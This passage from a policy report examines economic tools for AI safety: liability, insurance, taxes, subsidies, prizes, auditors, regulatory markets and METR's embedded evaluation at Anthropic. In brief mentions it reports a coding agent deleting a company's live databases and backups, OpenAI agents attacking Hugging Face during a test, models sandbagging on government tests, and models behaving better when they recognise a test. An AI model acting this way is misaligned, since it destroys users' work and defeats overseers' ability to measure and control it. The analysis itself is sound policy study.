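Tan acknowledges that no company or country could pay twice the cost of global ruin. He expects liability to work best for severe disasters that society would survive, and notes that even a smaller sum would narrow the suicide region. To avoid relying on courts after a catastrophe, he suggests that developers deposit money with an independent custodian before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. But his calculation of 2D assumes that a developer loses the money only if its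 system is unsafe, so the figure doesn't apply directly to this deposit. A developer that expected to win everything might also be willing to lose the deposit.

Weil's scheme relies on near misses to make developers more careful, but Tan doubts that a near miss would slow the race by itself. It might convince both sides that D is larger than they had thought, but a larger D would not change their choice. If each side believed its own system was safer than its rival's, a near miss could even make both hurry. In Tan's model, a near miss helps only if it leads governments to change what the winner gains or owes.

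### Cases and bills

Lawsuits over AI have so far concerned harm to particular people and businesses. According to *The coverage gap*, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because AI-written search summaries falsely claimed that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts and that it lost $25 million in sales in 2024. Air Canada had to honour a bereavement discount that its chatbot had made up. Other plaintiffs allege that chatbots encouraged suicides and murders.

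In the first two cases, a known system made a false statement to people who relied on it. Causation is much harder to prove when many systems contribute to a harm, or when someone else has altered an open-weight model. Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because a victim must still show whose system did the damage.

A 1996 law known as Section 230 has given American internet companies broad protection from lawsuits over what their users post. Moody's Analytics thinks the law may protect AI companies less because they help create the content, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defects in federal court.

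The European Union's 2024 product liability directive also treats software, including AI, as a product, and gave member states until December 2026 to adopt it. Victims must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence. Weil's proposal goes further and includes strict liability, punitive damages for uninsurable risks, and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the announcement of a talk he gave at Harvard College (2026).

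### How an insurer can make a developer more careful

Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive that a judgment-proof lab lacks. Suppose each lab in the two-lab game must insure against $600 billion in damages, and the insurer can see whether it rushes. Just to cover the expected damages, the insurer would have to charge $36 billion to a lab that rushed alone, or $30 billion to each if both rushed. Either premium is more than the $26.2 billion a lab gains by rushing, so both labs would be careful. The lab pays the premium before anything goes wrong, so it can't avoid the cost by going bankrupt. A lab with assets of $200 billion would have little reason to buy this much insurance voluntarily, because most of the benefit would go to strangers.

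If the insurer cannot see whether a lab rushes, it has to charge careful and careless labs the same premium. Insurance then creates moral hazard, meaning that a lab has less incentive to avoid a loss that someone else will pay for. When its rival is careful, a lab gains $14.2 billion by rushing if it risks $200 billion of its own money, and $26.2 billion if it is fully insured at a fixed premium.

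Insurers can reduce moral hazard by charging riskier clients more, leaving part of each loss with the client, inspecting clients' operations, refusing to pay for violations and making safety practices a condition of cover. They also sometimes fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance reduces harm only if these efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Critics point to insurers that underpriced risks to gain customers, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information that might help a plaintiff.

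Competition among insurers is one cause of these failures, just as competition among developers can make them less careful. An insurer that pays for safety research also helps its rivals, and one that imposes strict conditions may lose clients. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore recommends that a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by its policyholders, cover the catastrophic risks of a few major developers. The government would require developers to buy this insurance and would not let a developer use an insurer it alone owned.

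Trout, who wrote both papers, adds that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. A compulsory premium makes them pay according to the insurer's estimate instead of their own. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that stands to gain if developers need more insurance, although it did not fund the research. An insurer may also misjudge the risk of a catastrophe when there are no past claims to study.

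### The AI insurance market in 2026

Most insurance against AI risks still does little to encourage care because it is "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks insurers cover are covered silently, according to Hindustan Times. An insurer that hasn't noticed a risk can't charge careless clients more for it. A report co-written by researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI also found the risks largely unpriced, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Some people in the industry dismiss such warnings as part of a campaign to sell new policies.

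Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policies for much of the American market, published optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages property. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes a broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley, which applies to any claim arising from anyone's use or development of AI. But Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) finds that many AI losses still fall under older kinds of policy, such as product liability insurance for crashes of self-driving cars.

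Cyber insurers have moved in the opposite direction and now often promise to cover AI, as Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports. But a policy worth $5 million may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim, and it may not pay at all when there is no intruder. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, deleted the live databases and backups in nine seconds. The agent had a valid password-like token with too many permissions, so a policy against break-ins might not have paid.

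Insurers' greatest concern is that one faulty model could harm many clients at once. An Aon executive said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims caused by the same AI provider. Ordinary insurance works because few clients have accidents in the same year. That may not be true when so many businesses use the same developers' models.

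Specialist AI insurance is small but growing. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The cover in the two-lab example is 12,000 times as large. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Insurers often test a system in simulations before they cover it, which amounts to an audit, and some require safeguards.

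*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how insurance could improve safety more widely. Companies adopt precautions to lower their premiums, and the precautions become industry standards, which makes them cheaper for other companies to adopt. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry shares data on incidents and agrees on standards. One of its models is Underwriters Laboratories, an American body that has tested electrical products for insurers since the 1890s. For catastrophes, it suggests a mutual insurer owned by developers, bonds whose investors lose money after a disaster, and government support.

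### What nuclear insurance suggests for AI

The American nuclear industry faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited what the industry would owe after an accident and promised government money on top of private insurance. Plant operators later took over most of the government's share. Each site now has about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, for a total of around $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to cover the remaining claims.

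Trout proposes similar rules for AI disasters. Developers would be strictly liable up to a limit and would have to buy insurance for that amount. Victims would claim only against the developer, not the businesses that used its model, which would reduce lawsuits over who was responsible. Even without a limit, a company that goes bankrupt pays only part of the damage. Victims can therefore get more under these rules if the limit is higher than the company's assets and insurance covers the difference.

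Trout expects a liability limit much above $200 billion to make developers do less without making them more careful. In the two-lab game, however, a $200 billion limit is too low to prevent rushing, because a lab that rushes alone expects to pay only $12 billion and gains $26.2 billion. The numbers in the game are invented, but they show that a limit chosen to keep insurance affordable may be too low to stop a race.

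American nuclear insurers pooled their resources, so they didn't have to compete for clients by relaxing their standards. Their engineers regularly inspect plants and share advice with the operators. The operators also inspect one another through a separate industry body. Trout considers the arrangement a success, but the insurers have never had to pay for a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. They paid about $70 million after the accident at Three Mile Island.

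A shared fund would be harder to create for AI because there are so few developers. If five companies had to raise $200 billion in equal shares, each would owe $40 billion, about a year of OpenAI's revenue at its recent rate. Sharing the cost also weakens each company's incentive to be careful. If each lab in the game paid half of the damages after any catastrophe, no matter which had rushed, each would prefer to be careful only if damages exceeded $1,310 billion. A fund would therefore need to charge reckless members more, which requires inspectors who can identify them.

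## Taxes, subsidies and prizes

An insurance premium makes a developer pay for risk before any harm occurs. A government can do the same by taxing risky behaviour, or it can make care cheaper by subsidising it, and neither approach depends on a lawsuit.

### A tax equal to the harm

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou argued for taxing activities that harm other people. The tax on each extra unit should equal the harm that unit does to others. If an extra tonne of smoke does $50 of damage to a factory's neighbours, a tax of $50 a tonne leads the factory to cut its smoke wherever doing so costs less than $50 a tonne.

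In the two-lab game, a lab that rushes alone raises outsiders' expected loss from $200 billion to $600 billion, so a tax equal to that harm would be $400 billion. No lab could pay this, but a much smaller tax would deter rushing. Whatever its rival does, a lab gains $26.2 billion by rushing, so any tax on rushing above that amount would make both labs careful. Damages after a catastrophe would have to be far larger, because a lab that rushes will probably never owe them.

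A tax office can't observe rushing directly, so it would have to tax something it can measure. One candidate is computing power, since data centres keep records of their chips and electricity. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* warns that it is hard to separate AI from other work on the same machines.

A tax on gains in capability would be closer to the source of the danger, but a lab could lower its bill by training its model to do badly on the government's tests. A tax on release could rise with the number of users, which suits harms that grow with use, such as misinformation. But it would miss risks from unreleased models, including OpenAI's agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* recommends taxing close to the user when harm grows with use, and close to the developer when the harm is irreversible.

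Whatever the government taxes, it has to choose a rate. For catastrophes, the rate depends on their probability, which nobody knows, and an estimate ten times too high makes the tax ten times too high.

Recent American measures mostly have aims other than encouraging careful AI design. Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first state tax tied to data centres' electricity use. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Neither tax depends on how carefully a company designs its AI.

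An ordinary tax on profits could still slow a race by making victory less valuable. If a tax took half of the profits in the two-lab game, the gain from rushing would fall to $13.1 billion. A lab would then prefer to be careful if it had more than about $328 billion of other things to lose in a catastrophe, down from $655 billion without the tax.

The revenue could also pay for oversight. For 2026, Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, up to $10 million. Anthropic took in that much about every 80 minutes in the third quarter. Fees from tobacco manufacturers already help pay for that industry's regulator.

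### When the developer is more optimistic than the regulator

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer and a regulator who disagree about a product's risk. The developer can release the product to everyone at once, or try it on a limited number of users, learn about its harms and then decide whether to continue. The developer is usually more optimistic than the regulator, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic the developer is.

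Suppose a product would earn its developer $100 million. The regulator sees a 10% chance that it will do $2 billion of harm to others, and the developer sees a 1% chance. If the government taxes harm only after it happens, the developer expects to pay $20 million and releases the product, although the regulator expects $200 million of harm. Charging the $200 million in advance would stop the release.

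An advance tax would still tend to produce a trial of the wrong size. An optimistic developer expects the trial to lead to a profitable launch, so it enrols more users and exposes more people to the risk. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of users, a developer that expects twice as much later profit enrols four times as many people at the same tax rate. The regulator could correct this by charging optimists more, but developers would then understate the profit they expect.

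Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule instead. If the expected harm is low, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise it limits the number of users in a trial, then either approves the product or orders its withdrawal. Every developer that would have preferred a larger trial runs one at the limit, so the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes. If nobody can reverse a release, a trial has no value in the model, so the regulator either allows or forbids the product. A tax could have the same effect by confiscating the revenue of any developer that exceeded the limit, but it would then effectively be a prohibition.

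Guerreiro and colleagues see Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a trial of this kind, although the company did so voluntarily. Financial regulators use a similar method, letting firms test products on a few customers under supervision. Britain introduced it in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have adopted it since.

The case for approval assumes that the regulator's view of the risk is the right standard. A regulator that exaggerated the danger would block useful products. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that making firms pay for actual harm works well when developers know much more than regulators and courts can enforce the payments. An earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* found that approval or compulsory testing was not enough, and favoured testing combined with liability. Gans has since found that advance taxes can work in a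 different model without hidden beliefs. Choi and colleagues point out that Guerreiro and colleagues' model also leaves out the pressure of a race between developers.

### The price of computing power

A tax on chips makes both capability and safety research more expensive, and a subsidy makes both cheaper. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model labs that buy computing power and divide it between the two kinds of research. Better performance raises a lab's chance of winning, but it may also make the system harder to keep safe. The number θ measures this trade-off. A 1% increase in performance lowers safety, meaning the odds of avoiding a disaster, by about θ%.

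Suppose that performance and safety both rise with the square root of the computing power devoted to them, and that a lab's odds of avoiding a disaster are 9 to 1. If the lab doubles its computing power for both purposes, its performance rises by 41%. Its odds of avoiding a disaster improve to 10.7 to 1 if θ is 0.5, but fall to 6.4 to 1 if θ is 2, because the added danger from the more capable system then outweighs the extra safety work.

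In this example, more expensive computing power therefore improves safety among identical labs if θ is above 1 and reduces it if θ is below 1. In general, the threshold is the percentage gain in safety from 1% more computing power, divided by the percentage gain in performance. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that safety scores rise predictably with computing power, but acknowledge that this has been studied far less than performance. A government that taxed chips today could not be sure it was making AI safer.

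### Which lab to subsidise

A government could instead subsidize computing power for one lab. In one set of simulations by Jensen and colleagues, one lab gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same computing power, and a subsidy halves the price of computing power for whichever lab receives it.

When safety measures greatly reduce performance, subsidizing the weaker of two labs helps it catch up, which intensifies the race and leads both to skimp on safety. Subsidizing the stronger lab gives it a lead, part of which it can give up to invest in safety. When safety measures reduce performance only slightly, both labs are willing to invest in them. The subsidy should then go to the weaker lab, because giving it to the stronger one would put the weaker one under more pressure to skimp on safety.

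This reversal occurs when either lab could cause a disaster. If only the winner's system could cause one, the stronger lab is the better one to subsidise, unless greater capability makes systems much easier to keep safe. In these simulations, it is best to subsidise neither lab where the trade-off between safety and performance is steepest. A subsidy so large that no rival can win makes disaster very unlikely, but this result assumes that the winner gains nothing from further increases in capability.

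If two labs differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less worried lab is often safer than subsidising the more worried one, because the more worried lab is less inclined to cut corners on safety when it falls behind. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, and did not prove that they always hold.

Public money for the leading lab would also increase its market power. Choi and colleagues instead advise supporting academics and open-weight models, and a government can't fully follow both recommendations with the same chips. If it thinks safety greatly reduces performance, it has to decide whether a closer race or a more concentrated market is the greater danger.

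Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which the government develops AI itself. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), in their model a public AI project that put safety before speed could make private rivals more cautious. This would add a developer without strengthening the leading company, but it would work only if politicians did not start demanding speed.

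### Tax credits for safety research

Subsidising safety research instead of chips avoids favouring one lab. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI labs spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. They favour using the tax code because it can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. This approach answers the objection that strict rules would slow American companies but not Chinese ones.

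Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25% tax credit for research on security and responsible development. To claim it, a company would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public safety policy. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reports that the technology advocacy group began asking Republicans in March 2025 to include the credit in that year's budget package. Such packages need only a simple majority in the Senate, so a tax measure may pass where other AI legislation would stall.

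American companies already get tax breaks for research of every kind. Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies* describes a federal credit worth up to 20% of research spending above a base amount, and a July 2025 law that lets companies deduct domestic research costs immediately. A special credit for safety research would have to outweigh the tax breaks that capability research receives.

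A credit of 25% may also be too small. In the first section's hypothetical example, a firm that would bear a quarter of the harm refused to spend $50 million on a month of testing that was worth only $25 million to it. The credit would lower the cost to $37.5 million, so the firm would still refuse. It would need a credit of more than 50% to run this test, and 75% to take every precaution whose benefit to society exceeds its cost. These figures assume the credit covers the whole cost, but much of the cost of a delay is lost sales, which a research credit doesn't cover.

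The proposal's value also depends on whether Congress writes it as an income exemption or a tax credit. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of a company that spends $40 million on qualifying research and can exempt $10 million of its income from tax. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, this saves the company $2.1 million, or about 5% of its spending. A credit in the usual sense would cut its tax bill by the full $10 million.

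### Prizes and public purchasing

A prize pays for a result, so its sponsor doesn't have to decide in advance who is likely to succeed. For example, independent researchers could plant hidden faults in several models, and the government could offer $50 million for the first published method that reliably finds them. Every developer could then use the method.

congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) summarises a Senate bill that includes prizes for "grand challenges", in a programme that would end after five years. A House discussion draft, Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act*, also has a section on federal grand challenges. These prizes would improve safety only if the government chose safety problems as the challenges.

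Prize entrants must pay for their own work until they win, which favours large companies. Grants provide money in advance, which helps universities and small teams. congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through Safe AI Research Grants* describes a House bill that would fund research on safer models, and lists industry influence over standards as one of the bill's risks.

In an advance purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, at a set price, if it meets a specification. This reassures a developer that someone will pay for extra care. A procurement standard does something similar for products already on the market. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* recommends favouring systems with verified safety, and compares the opportunity to Volvo's success in selling safer cars.

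The hypothetical safety feature for AI agents costs $30 a year per licence and prevents $100 of damage, but mostly to strangers, so a private client would pay only $20 for it. A government that bought a million licences with the feature would pay an extra $30 million a year and prevent $100 million of damage. If most of the cost lay in developing the feature, the seller might then include it for everyone. But the seller could also offer the government a safer version and leave the public version unchanged, as Anthropic already sells versions of one model with different safeguards.

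### Paying for results instead of labels

The main weakness of a safety subsidy is that companies can relabel ordinary product work as safety work. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025) criticizes "safety-washing", in which a company makes a show of safety while doing little about the danger. The proposed American credit covers eight fields, including data privacy and collaboration between people and AI, where companies already do research to please customers.

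Suppose a company that spent $40 million on safety research last year relabels $10 million of product research as safety research. Its recorded safety spending rises to $50 million, so it qualifies for a $12.5 million credit without doing any new research. If the credit applies to all qualifying research, as in Haykel's example, even an honest company that raises its safety spending from $39 million to $40 million gets $10 million for an increase of $1 million. Paying only for the increase would solve this second problem but not the relabelling.

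The requirement to publish would help, because other researchers could see what the money had paid for. But Americans for Responsible Innovation would let companies withhold sensitive findings, and this exception would probably cover some of the most important work on weapons and cyberattacks.

A government could tie the payment to a test instead. It might pay a developer only if skilled attackers spent 1,000 hours trying to get its model to help with a biological weapon and failed. The attackers would have to change their methods from year to year, since a company can train its model to pass a fixed test. They would also need to check that the model still answered legitimate questions, because a model that refused everything would otherwise pass.

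Tests like this are better for checking safeguards against misuse than for assessing the risk of losing control, because a model might behave well only while people are testing it. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a lab gets cheaper computing power in return for committing to a certain level of safety. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers.

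Paying in yearly instalments would make it easier to withhold money from a company that broke its commitment. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a new team working on severe risks from AI, but disbanded the team less than a year later. Under a contract with instalments, OpenAI would have lost the remaining payments.

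## Auditors, embedded evaluators and licensed private regulators

An insurer setting a premium, a government paying for safety results and a client choosing an AI agent all need to know how careful a developer has been. The developer can tell them, but it has a reason to exaggerate. An outside checker can be more reliable if it has enough access to judge and doesn't profit from a favorable finding.

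An audit could create a market for the hypothetical $30 safety feature, which sellers of AI agents can leave out because clients can't see it. Suppose an auditor charges $10 million a year to verify the feature and the seller has a million licences, so the audit adds $10 to the cost of each. A client that would avoid $100 of damage can pay the extra $40 and still save $60. Clients still won't pay to protect strangers. But an insurer could use the auditor's findings to charge careless developers more, and a court could use them to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

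A certificate is informative only if careless developers usually fail to get one. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and an auditor passes every careful one. If it also passes one careless developer in ten, a certified developer has a 91% chance of being careful. If it passes nine careless developers in ten, the chance is 53%, barely above the 50% chance before the audit.

### Testing, auditing and certifying

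Tests such as red-teaming examine a model's behaviour, while audits examine the company, including whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model in use and what staff do when a model misbehaves. Certifiers check whether a model or company meets a written standard. Buyers and insurers can use a certificate without understanding the details, but someone must first write a standard that separates safe systems from dangerous ones.

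Outside evaluators used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three weaknesses of this practice. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's controls, which nobody can assess by questioning the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for signs of deception, concludes that testing the final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

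An audit needs staff and time as well as access. Three outside researchers investigated OpenAI after that attack and had six days on its premises, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

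### Regulatory markets

An auditor usually checks a company against rules that somebody else wrote. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that private bodies write the detailed rules as well as check compliance. They argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write technical rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves aren't accountable to the public.

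In a regulatory market, the government first sets the outcome it requires, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars or a minimum time that a model must withstand skilled attackers. Private companies or non-profits then apply for a licence to regulate by showing that their methods can achieve this outcome.

Every developer must buy regulation from one of these licensed bodies and submit to its rules and inspections. Developers choose which regulator to hire and can switch later. The government monitors how well each regulator's clients meet the required outcome, and it can suspend or withdraw the regulator's licence.

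Competition between private regulators is supposed to make regulation cheaper without making it weaker. Suppose one regulator requires an extra month of testing that costs a developer $50 million, while another invents an automated monitor that prevents the same harm for $10 million. Developers will switch to the second regulator, and the first will have to improve its methods. A government agency with no competitors would have less reason to look for the cheaper method.

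Some politicians and executives now take the idea seriously. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models, by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Clark and Amodei helped found a company that such bodies would regulate, so their support doesn't show that the bodies would be strict.

The government also has to notice when a private regulator is failing. That is feasible for car accidents, which happen often enough to measure. But suppose a lax regulator lets the yearly chance of a catastrophe rise from 1% to 2%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe falls only from 90% to 82%, so the government would learn almost nothing about the regulator's quality from a decade without one. For rare disasters, it would have to judge regulators by near misses and test results, which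 requires some of the technical expertise that Hadfield and Clark say it lacks.

### Whether regulators would compete by being lenient

Developers may choose the second regulator in the example because its monitor works, or because the regulator asks less of them. In the two-lab game, a lab gains $26.2 billion by rushing. If a private regulator expects to earn $500 million over the life of its licence, the lab could offer it twice that much in fees to ignore the rushing and still keep more than $25 billion of the gain. The threat of losing the licence is therefore a weak deterrent unless the government adds heavy penalties. Even without an improper offer, a regulator that earned equal fees from each of the five main American developers would lose a fifth of its revenue if one left.

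Credit ratings show what can go wrong when those being evaluated pay the evaluator. A rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors once paid for these ratings, but in the 1970s the main American agencies began charging the borrowers instead. Many investors could buy only highly rated bonds, so a high rating was valuable to borrowers, who could take their business to whichever agency promised the best one.

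Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their top rating to many securities backed by risky home loans. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. Leniency contributed to the inflated ratings, but so did poor data and models that underestimated how far house prices could fall together.

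Two studies of ordinary corporate bonds isolate the effect of incentives better. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares ratings from Moody's, which began charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's, which began in 1974. Between those years, Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging borrowers too, its ratings rose to match. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studies the growth of a third agency, Fitch. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well.

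The agencies had reputations to protect, but this didn't prevent the decline. An important difference in a regulatory market is that the government would monitor the private regulators and could close them down. But the American government had formal power to decide which agencies' ratings counted for regulatory purposes, and it didn't use that power in time to stop the decline.

### The trial in Gujarat

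*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial in India that tested whether different incentives would make auditors more honest. Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit, and each factory normally picks and pays its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, over two years.

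For these factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Engineers returned to some of the factories to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the repeat measurements indicated that 59% did, which implies that more than half of the factories with a clean report were breaking the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

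The factories responded by cutting their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much factories typically differ). The largest cuts came from the dirtiest factories, which the state was most likely to punish. More honest audits therefore changed behaviour, but in a place where a regulator could act on the results.

The trial tested all these changes together, so it can't show, for example, how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Smoke is also much easier to measure than the chance that an AI model will escape control, so if two competent evaluators disagree about a model, that doesn't necessarily mean the first was dishonest.

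A similar arrangement would still be possible for AI. Five developers could each pay $20 million a year, less than three hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, into a common fund. The government could assign evaluators at random from an approved list and hire a second team to repeat some of their work. But there are so few developers and qualified evaluators that they would soon know one another well, and evaluators might hope for jobs at the companies they check, a conflict that random assignment doesn't remove.

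Assigning regulators by lot would also take away developers' choice of regulator, which drives Hadfield and Clark's market. A regulator that gets its clients by lot has no commercial reason to find cheaper methods, unless the government assigns more clients to regulators that have done well. Governments may prefer to let developers choose their regulators for frequent, measurable harms and to assign regulators for catastrophic ones.

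### Paying regulators to stay vigilant

A government could also reward private regulators directly, but a reward that seems sensible can backfire. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market using evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually copy the strategies that earn the most. It compares a bounty, which a regulator earns only when it catches unsafe behaviour, with a payment that the regulator keeps unless the government discovers that it missed something.

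The bounty fails when developers learn how thorough their regulators are. Suppose a thorough inspection costs a regulator $1 million more than a superficial one, and the bounty is $5 million. Developers are careful if they expect a thorough inspection and reckless otherwise. Neither regulator earns the bounty, because the thorough one has nothing to find and the superficial one misses everything. The superficial regulator has saved $1 million, so other regulators copy it and safety declines.

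Under the alternative, both regulators receive $5 million, but the superficial one loses it if the government discovers what it missed. Thorough inspection is then more profitable as long as the government discovers more than one in five such failures. Bova and colleagues call this a vigilant incentive. Unlike a bounty, it pays a regulator whose clients are safe because they expect to be caught if they aren't.

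The calculation depends on the government catching mistakes without repeating all of the regulators' work. It could re-examine a random sample of that work, as in Gujarat. This incentive is weakest for failures that a second inspection would also miss.

### State legislation

A California bill, SB 813, proposed parts of such a system. As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the state's attorney general could have authorised private bodies to certify AI models, and could have revoked that authority. Certification would have been voluntary, unlike in Hadfield and Clark's scheme, and developers who obtained it would have gained a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage.

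Legal protection is a valuable reward for certification, and it could make leniency more dangerous. A developer with $200 billion to lose in court would pay a great deal for a certificate. Strict certification would protect the public in place of lawsuits, but a lax certifier would let the developer escape both lawsuits and real scrutiny.

The 2025 version of AB 1405, a California bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required people who carry out AI audits under state law to enrol with a state agency from 2027. It would also have given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. The bill didn't require any developer to have an audit, but such a register makes it easier to exclude bad auditors once another law has created demand for audits.

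Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass Illinois's SB 315 in early 2026. He describes it, along with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as transparency legislation. He says such laws are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. An auditor can then compare what a company has published with what it does.

Disclosure and audits can both become a formality. Zvi Mowshowitz argues on thezvi that a company could easily satisfy a requirement for risk reports without taking them seriously. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate one of its own. He worries that a law may lead companies to produce documents for the auditor that have little bearing on their decisions.

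### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside assessors, known as embedded evaluators. The evaluators' first agreements show how much of a company an outsider may now see.

Anthropic began with six people from the non-profit METR. They have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models' neural networks.

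Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly object to them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This gives METR a stronger position than it had earlier in the year, when the companies participating in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* approved which non-public information it could disclose.

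Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the claims about chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

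A separate METR investigation, which began before the embedded programme, gives an idea of what such access can produce. METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and found that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

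In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic let METR contradict it publicly shortly before the company's stock-market listing, which is some evidence that METR was independent.

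However, readers could not check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say so and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he argued that revealing what caused the acceleration could help other developers go faster.

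That is a serious argument, because publishing a faster way to build AI could intensify the race. Withholding it also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's conclusions without publishing the evidence, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements.

### OpenAI's assessors

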